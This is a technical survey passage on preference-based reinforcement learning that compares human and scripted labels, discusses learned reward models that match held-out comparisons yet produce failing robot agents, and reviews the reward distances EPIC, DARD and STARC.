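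Human labels worked better than scripted ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions had asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The evidence is limited because each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers had also removed penalties for large motor forces from the true rewards because viewers cannot see those forces. This brought the scripted teacher's judgments closer to what people could see.

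Later work suggests that the choice of labeller can change how much better one reward model looks than another. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward *r̂*ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step *t*, and the weight *w*ₜ depends on the whole segment. The model can therefore give a sudden fall more influence than the steps around it. The researchers did the labelling themselves, with 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset. They then trained agents from stored trajectories. The table shows average scores with these human labels.

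| Tasks | Trained on the true reward | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer has a clear advantage over the standard model in the mazes and a small one on the arm. For the hopper and walker, most of its advantage comes from one of four datasets, where it scored 84.5 and the standard model scored 11.6. The standard model did better with scripted labels than with human labels on some of the easier tasks, while Preference Transformer did well with both. Testing only with a scripted teacher would therefore have hidden part of the standard model's weakness.

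Kim and colleagues also found that their own answers often disagreed with the scripted teacher's. In the maze, for example, people considered which way the ant was heading, but the scripted teacher did not. The regret model predicts this kind of difference, although Kim and colleagues did not fit that model to their labels.

A 2026 comparison found a smaller gap. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people over seven datasets. Four people without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks, and the scores on those tasks changed by less than two points. (Two of the arm tasks have identical scripted scores and spreads, so one of those entries may be a copying error.)

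Nearly all of the drop comes from the walker, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset. The human labels for that dataset came from Kim and colleagues, whose own reward models all scored between 108 and 111 on it. The labels were good enough to learn from, so the drop may have more to do with the method or the number of labels it used.

People can prefer the segment with the lower return (summed reward) even when they see both returns. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each segment's true return above the video as a tiebreaker. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, however, found that displaying the return made people's answers agree with it more often.

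Researchers often add errors to scripted teachers' labels to make them more like human labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, gives its simulated users different priorities and then alters 16% or 28% of their labels. Collecting more labels will average out random errors, but it will not correct the mismatch when people consistently judge by something other than summed reward. A method can therefore tolerate random errors well and still infer the wrong preferences from people's labels.

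### Dynamics-aware methods tested with people

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED only with simulated teachers, so the label savings they report are for scripted labels. The difference between scripted and human labels could matter on the tasks where REED did best. Suppose one segment shows a robot getting up from the floor and another shows a robot walking quickly but starting to topple. A scripted teacher that adds up speed and posture may prefer the second, while a person may prefer the first. The REED experiments don't show whether next-state prediction would help more or less with human labels than with scripted ones.

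The main evaluation of Hindsight PRIOR also uses hand-coded rewards as its target, although Verma and Metcalf justify the method by citing research on human attention. Preference Transformer gives their premise some indirect support. The weights it learned from human labels peaked when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over, so some moments seem to count more than others. This doesn't show that a world model's attention would pick out the same moments.

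Three other methods that use the dynamics, FB-PbRL, ReQueST and DROPJ, have been tested with people, although ReQueST's labellers rated clips instead of comparing them. These studies show that people can train agents through learned dynamics models. They do not measure how many labels the dynamics model saves, because none of them compares the same method with and without it on the same human labels.

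Such a test of REED would take only about 18 hours of labelling, at four seconds per answer. It would compare REED with 50 human labels per run to PEBBLE with 500, using ten runs of each method on each of three simulated bodies, for a total of 16,500 answers.

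## Rewards that fit the comparisons and still fail

Users who lack a true reward can test a reward model on labelled pairs held out from training. But a model can pick the preferred segment in over 95% of these pairs and still produce an agent that fails at its task.

### Accurate reward models, failing agents

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by running a skilled policy and replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A scripted teacher that made no errors then compared 52,326 pairs of trajectories per task. The table shows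 each reward network's accuracy on new pairs and how often agents succeeded after a million training steps.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failure, because it optimized the learned reward well. In Reacher, under the learned reward, the failing agent scored 45.0, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4.

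The feeding task shows how a learned reward can fit the comparisons and still fail. Let *d* be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. In simplified form, the true reward was −|*d*| and the network learned something close to −*d*. The two are identical in front of the face, where nearly all the trajectories ran, so comparisons there could not distinguish them. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The error did not show up in the test pairs because they came from the same kind of trajectory as the training pairs.

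In Reacher, the network relied on features irrelevant to the task. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the network also received the joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates. Good states in the training data happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight, and the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the model misused a relevant feature.

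Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 did not solve the problem either. Success rose from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching, though it rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding. But for a running cheetah, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. The cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input. Good results on such a task are therefore weak evidence that a method will identify a more complicated reward.

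### Wrong labels and missing information

A noisy teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on its answers predicted new pairs at least as accurately as those trained on perfect answers, but led to far worse agents. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse agent than one with 98.5%.

Leaving relevant information out of the reward model's input also lowered success. In the Feeding task, when the input excluded the food, the agent held the spoon near the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded 4% of the time. Including the food raised success to 97%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task.

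Tien and colleagues tried two remedies that should keep an agent's behaviour close to the reward model's training data. In one, they penalised the agent for visiting states that another network scored as unlike that data. The agent exploited that network too, and performed even worse. In the other, they collected new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed low, but the agent still performed poorly. This preliminary result is evidence against assuming that labelling throughout training will expose every mistake.

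### Colour instead of size

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a visual example of the problem. A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows accuracy on comparisons from camera images.

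| Task | Standard model, original colours | Standard model, swapped | Trained on all four tasks, swapped | All four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is much worse than guessing. The reward model for pulling had learned to favour a colour, and it consistently applied this rule after the colour stopped indicating size. Accuracy dropped less with exact readings instead of images, falling to 54% for picking and staying at 99% for pushing.

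The last column comes from a method called ReCouPLe, in which each label includes a reason, here "the cube is larger". A language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ. The reward is φᵀθ. ReCouPLe splits it into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$r_{\parallel} = \frac{(\phi^{\top}\psi)(\psi^{\top}\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}, \qquad r_{\perp} = \phi^{\top}\theta - r_{\parallel}$$

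The Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the first part. In the version shown in the table, another term penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories. The network then has to represent the preference along the reason's direction.

These formulas allow the network to place colour there. In a single task, "red" and "larger" fit the labels equally well. Comparing tasks rules out colour, because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two, while the reason stays the same. That variation also explains why training on four tasks helped the standard model even without reasons. In a two-task test, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the standard model only marginally, because every extra pair had the same coincidence of colour and size. All the labels and reasons were simulated, and people may give vaguer or less reliable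 reasons.

Label errors can also depend on features of the segments. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that some such errors badly hurt the performance of a leading noise-robust method, and that a method with no noise filter did better in most settings. A likely explanation is that filters look for labels to which the reward model assigns low probability. If a labeller misjudges every segment with a certain feature, the wrong labels are consistent, and the model can fit them as if they reflected a real preference. Labels from language models showed similar errors.

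An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so agents could learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. A failure after deployment may therefore come from the policy, the reward model or both.

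### What next-state prediction might change

Neither Tien and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues trained their reward models to predict next states, so their results do not show whether REED would have avoided these mistakes. It could plausibly have helped or done harm.

Next-state training should help against unpredictable distractions, such as random flicker in a camera image. Encoding the flicker doesn't improve the prediction, so training does little to make the network encode it. But joint speed in Reacher is highly predictable and is needed to predict the next joint angles, so a network trained this way would represent speed well, and the last layer could easily give it weight. Colour is also predictable, since a red cube will still be red at the next step. Unlabelled transitions can teach a network that colour and size persist, but they can't teach it which of the two the labeller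 cares about.

Unlabelled data would not fix the Feeding error either. If the replay buffer contained movements behind the head, next-state training could give the network good features for those positions, but the sign of the reward there would still depend on extrapolating from labels collected in front of the face.

Rare events raise the opposite concern, that the features will leave out something important. Suppose a robot spills food in one transition out of 10,000. The cosine loss on a single transition ranges from −1 to 1, so predicting every spill perfectly can lower the average loss by at most 0.0002. The labels can make up for this only if some of the labeled segments contain spills. About 0.5% of 50-step segments do, so 500 comparisons, with 1,000 segments, would include about five, and 50 comparisons would probably include none or one. Using a tenth as many labels therefore also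 removes most of the evidence about rare events, unless the program deliberately searches for them.

The Itch Scratching task provides some empirical support for this worry, though the experiment did not use a next-state model. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward network received all the inputs needed to detect a successful scratch but failed to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating a successful scratch, performance rose sharply. Next-state prediction would supply such a feature only if a successful scratch changed what happened next in some distinctive way.

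### Shaping and changed dynamics

A reward can also lead to the right behaviour in training and fail when the environment changes. The usual example involves potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to states with a higher potential Φ:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory of *T* steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the bonuses add up to γ^*T*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which the agent cannot influence. Shaping therefore does not change the best policy, whatever the dynamics.

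That guarantee requires a reward that depends on the actual next state. Most of the reward networks in preference-based reinforcement learning, including REED's, take only the current state and action. They can represent the shaped reward only by averaging over the next states that the old dynamics produced:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

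A robot in a hall can go left to room A or right to room B. It then leaves the room, and the episode ends. The true reward is 1 for leaving room A and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Let Φ be 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go left in the hall | 0 | 1 |
| Go right in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Leave room A | 1 | 0 |
| Leave room B | 0 | 0 |

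Under the old dynamics, going left earns a total of 1 with either reward and going right earns 0. An engineer then swaps the controls, so that going left leads to room B. Going right now earns 1 under the true reward, but the shaped reward still gives 1 for going left, so an agent trained on it will go to room B and earn no true reward. Retraining the agent on the shaped reward does not help, because the old dynamics are built into that reward.

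A reward model that also took the next state as input could reward entering room A by either action, and it would still work after the swap. But before the swap, no robot had entered room A by going right, so no label would have tested the network's reward for doing so.

REED can also fail when the dynamics change, because its features encode where actions used to lead. Retraining the features on new transitions would update the predictions, but the last layer's weights were fitted to the old features and might no longer give sensible rewards. A model that computed reward only from the predicted next state could keep its reward function when the dynamics model was replaced, but it would ignore the effort each action takes.

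### Which rewards comparisons can tell apart

Whether labels can expose a shaping term depends on what the labeller compares. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which rewards remain possible after an unlimited number of labels, assuming that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level.

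| What the labeller compares | What the labels leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Complete trajectories from the starting states | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Pieces of trajectories of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

In the example of the robot in the hall, both rewards give the complete trajectories totals of 1 and 0, so they predict the same answers. If the labeller sees only the first step, the true reward gives 0 for both actions and predicts a 50% chance of either answer, while the shaped reward predicts that left will win 73% of the time. Enough labels on short segments would reveal the shaping. In practice, segments all have the same length, which leaves the constant offset undetermined. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits for future work.

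They also prove a stronger negative result for data that can be computed from a Q-function, such as expert demonstrations. For any state and action whose outcome changes, the data place essentially no constraint on the expected reward under the new dynamics. The theorem assumes that the reward may depend on the next state. It covers labels based on regret, which can be computed from the optimal Q-function, but not labels based on summed reward. So if people judge by regret, even unlimited labels from one environment cannot guarantee a reward that works in another. The learned advantage contains a shaping term whose potential is the old optimal value *V*\*.

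Transfer can nevertheless succeed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, learned a reward from scripted comparisons in a small maze, then moved the wall and trained new agents. Agents trained on the learned reward averaged a true return of −5.0 in the new maze, compared with −6.6 for agents trained on the true reward. This was a mild test because rewards learned for this maze contain little shaping, according to Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, who repeated part of the experiment.

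### EPIC: comparing rewards without training an agent

Training an agent is a slow way to test a learned reward, and it can miss errors. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that compares reward functions directly.

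EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If a shaping term raises the potential of *s′*, the reward for arriving there goes up, but the average reward for leaving it goes down by an amount that cancels the rise. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions:

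$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, offset and positive scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. It can detect differences that would not show in a trained agent's behavior. In a small grid with a cliff, two rewards had the same best route as long as the agent never slipped, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the agent can slip, the best route under one of them detours away from the edge.

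A small distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The bound is

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

where *K* is at least 1 and grows when the sampled transitions cover the best policies' behaviour poorly. It is very loose. With rewards of size 1, γ = 0.95 and a distance of 0.1, the guaranteed loss is at most 32 in the best case, when no policy could lose more than 40.

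EPIC distances can be badly misleading, depending on which transitions are used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a false goal in a remote corner of the maze. Random exploration seldom reached that corner, and on transitions collected that way Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017. The reward learned from comparisons scored worse, at 0.069, although agents trained on it did well and agents trained on Mirage failed. When the transitions came from a mix of random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with learned rewards. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training trajectories (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained agent visited (0.707 against 0.598).

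### DARD: staying near possible transitions

EPIC draws *s* and *S′* independently, so it also evaluates learned rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step, where those rewards are unreliable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that an agent moving one cell at a time in a 10 × 10 grid can experience fewer than 400 of the 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state.

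The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps EPIC's correlation step but uses a model of the dynamics in the adjustment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here *S′* is a state the model predicts after a random action in *s*, and *S″* is a state it predicts after a random action in *s′*. Only the last term can still involve impossible transitions from *S′* to *S″*, and these two states are usually close together.

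Wulfe and colleagues compared both distances on a version of Reacher. The table shows results for transitions from random actions, with distances measured from the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from scores for each step | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
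| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the reward learned from comparisons above the one learned from scores, although the agent trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranks them correctly, and did so again with transitions from an expert. But its distances for the two rewards are close together while the returns are far apart, so they gave little indication of how large the failure would be. In the other environment, all the agents performed about equally well, so the evidence that DARD can identify a bad learned reward comes mainly from one row of results.

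DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions earn almost the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. In a maze with short time steps, the DARD distance between a learned reward and the true one was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. Making each step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. This problem is likely to occur in robots with fast controllers and smooth rewards. DARD is also affected by errors in its dynamics model, and it ignores differences that would matter only if the dynamics changed. For the robot in the hall, DARD with the old dynamics model would miss differences in the reward for going left into room B.

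Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise both distances. They argue that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies and measures the loss in the wrong way, and they note that DARD came without any such guarantee. Their own family of distances bounds the worst possible loss from above and below for a given environment. One version removes shaping by means of the value function *V*^π of some fixed policy:

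$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

Estimating *V*^π in a large environment takes extra training, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can be nearly as demanding as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid. They propose a variant of EPIC for cases where only a few transitions have known rewards.

All these distances compare the learned reward with a reference reward. A benchmark provides the true reward for this, but a user with human labels does not have it. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models on different data or with different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would catch errors peculiar to one model, but not the error in the cube experiments. There, the larger cube had the same colour in every comparison for a task, so models trained on different subsets of those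 comparisons could all agree on the wrong feature.
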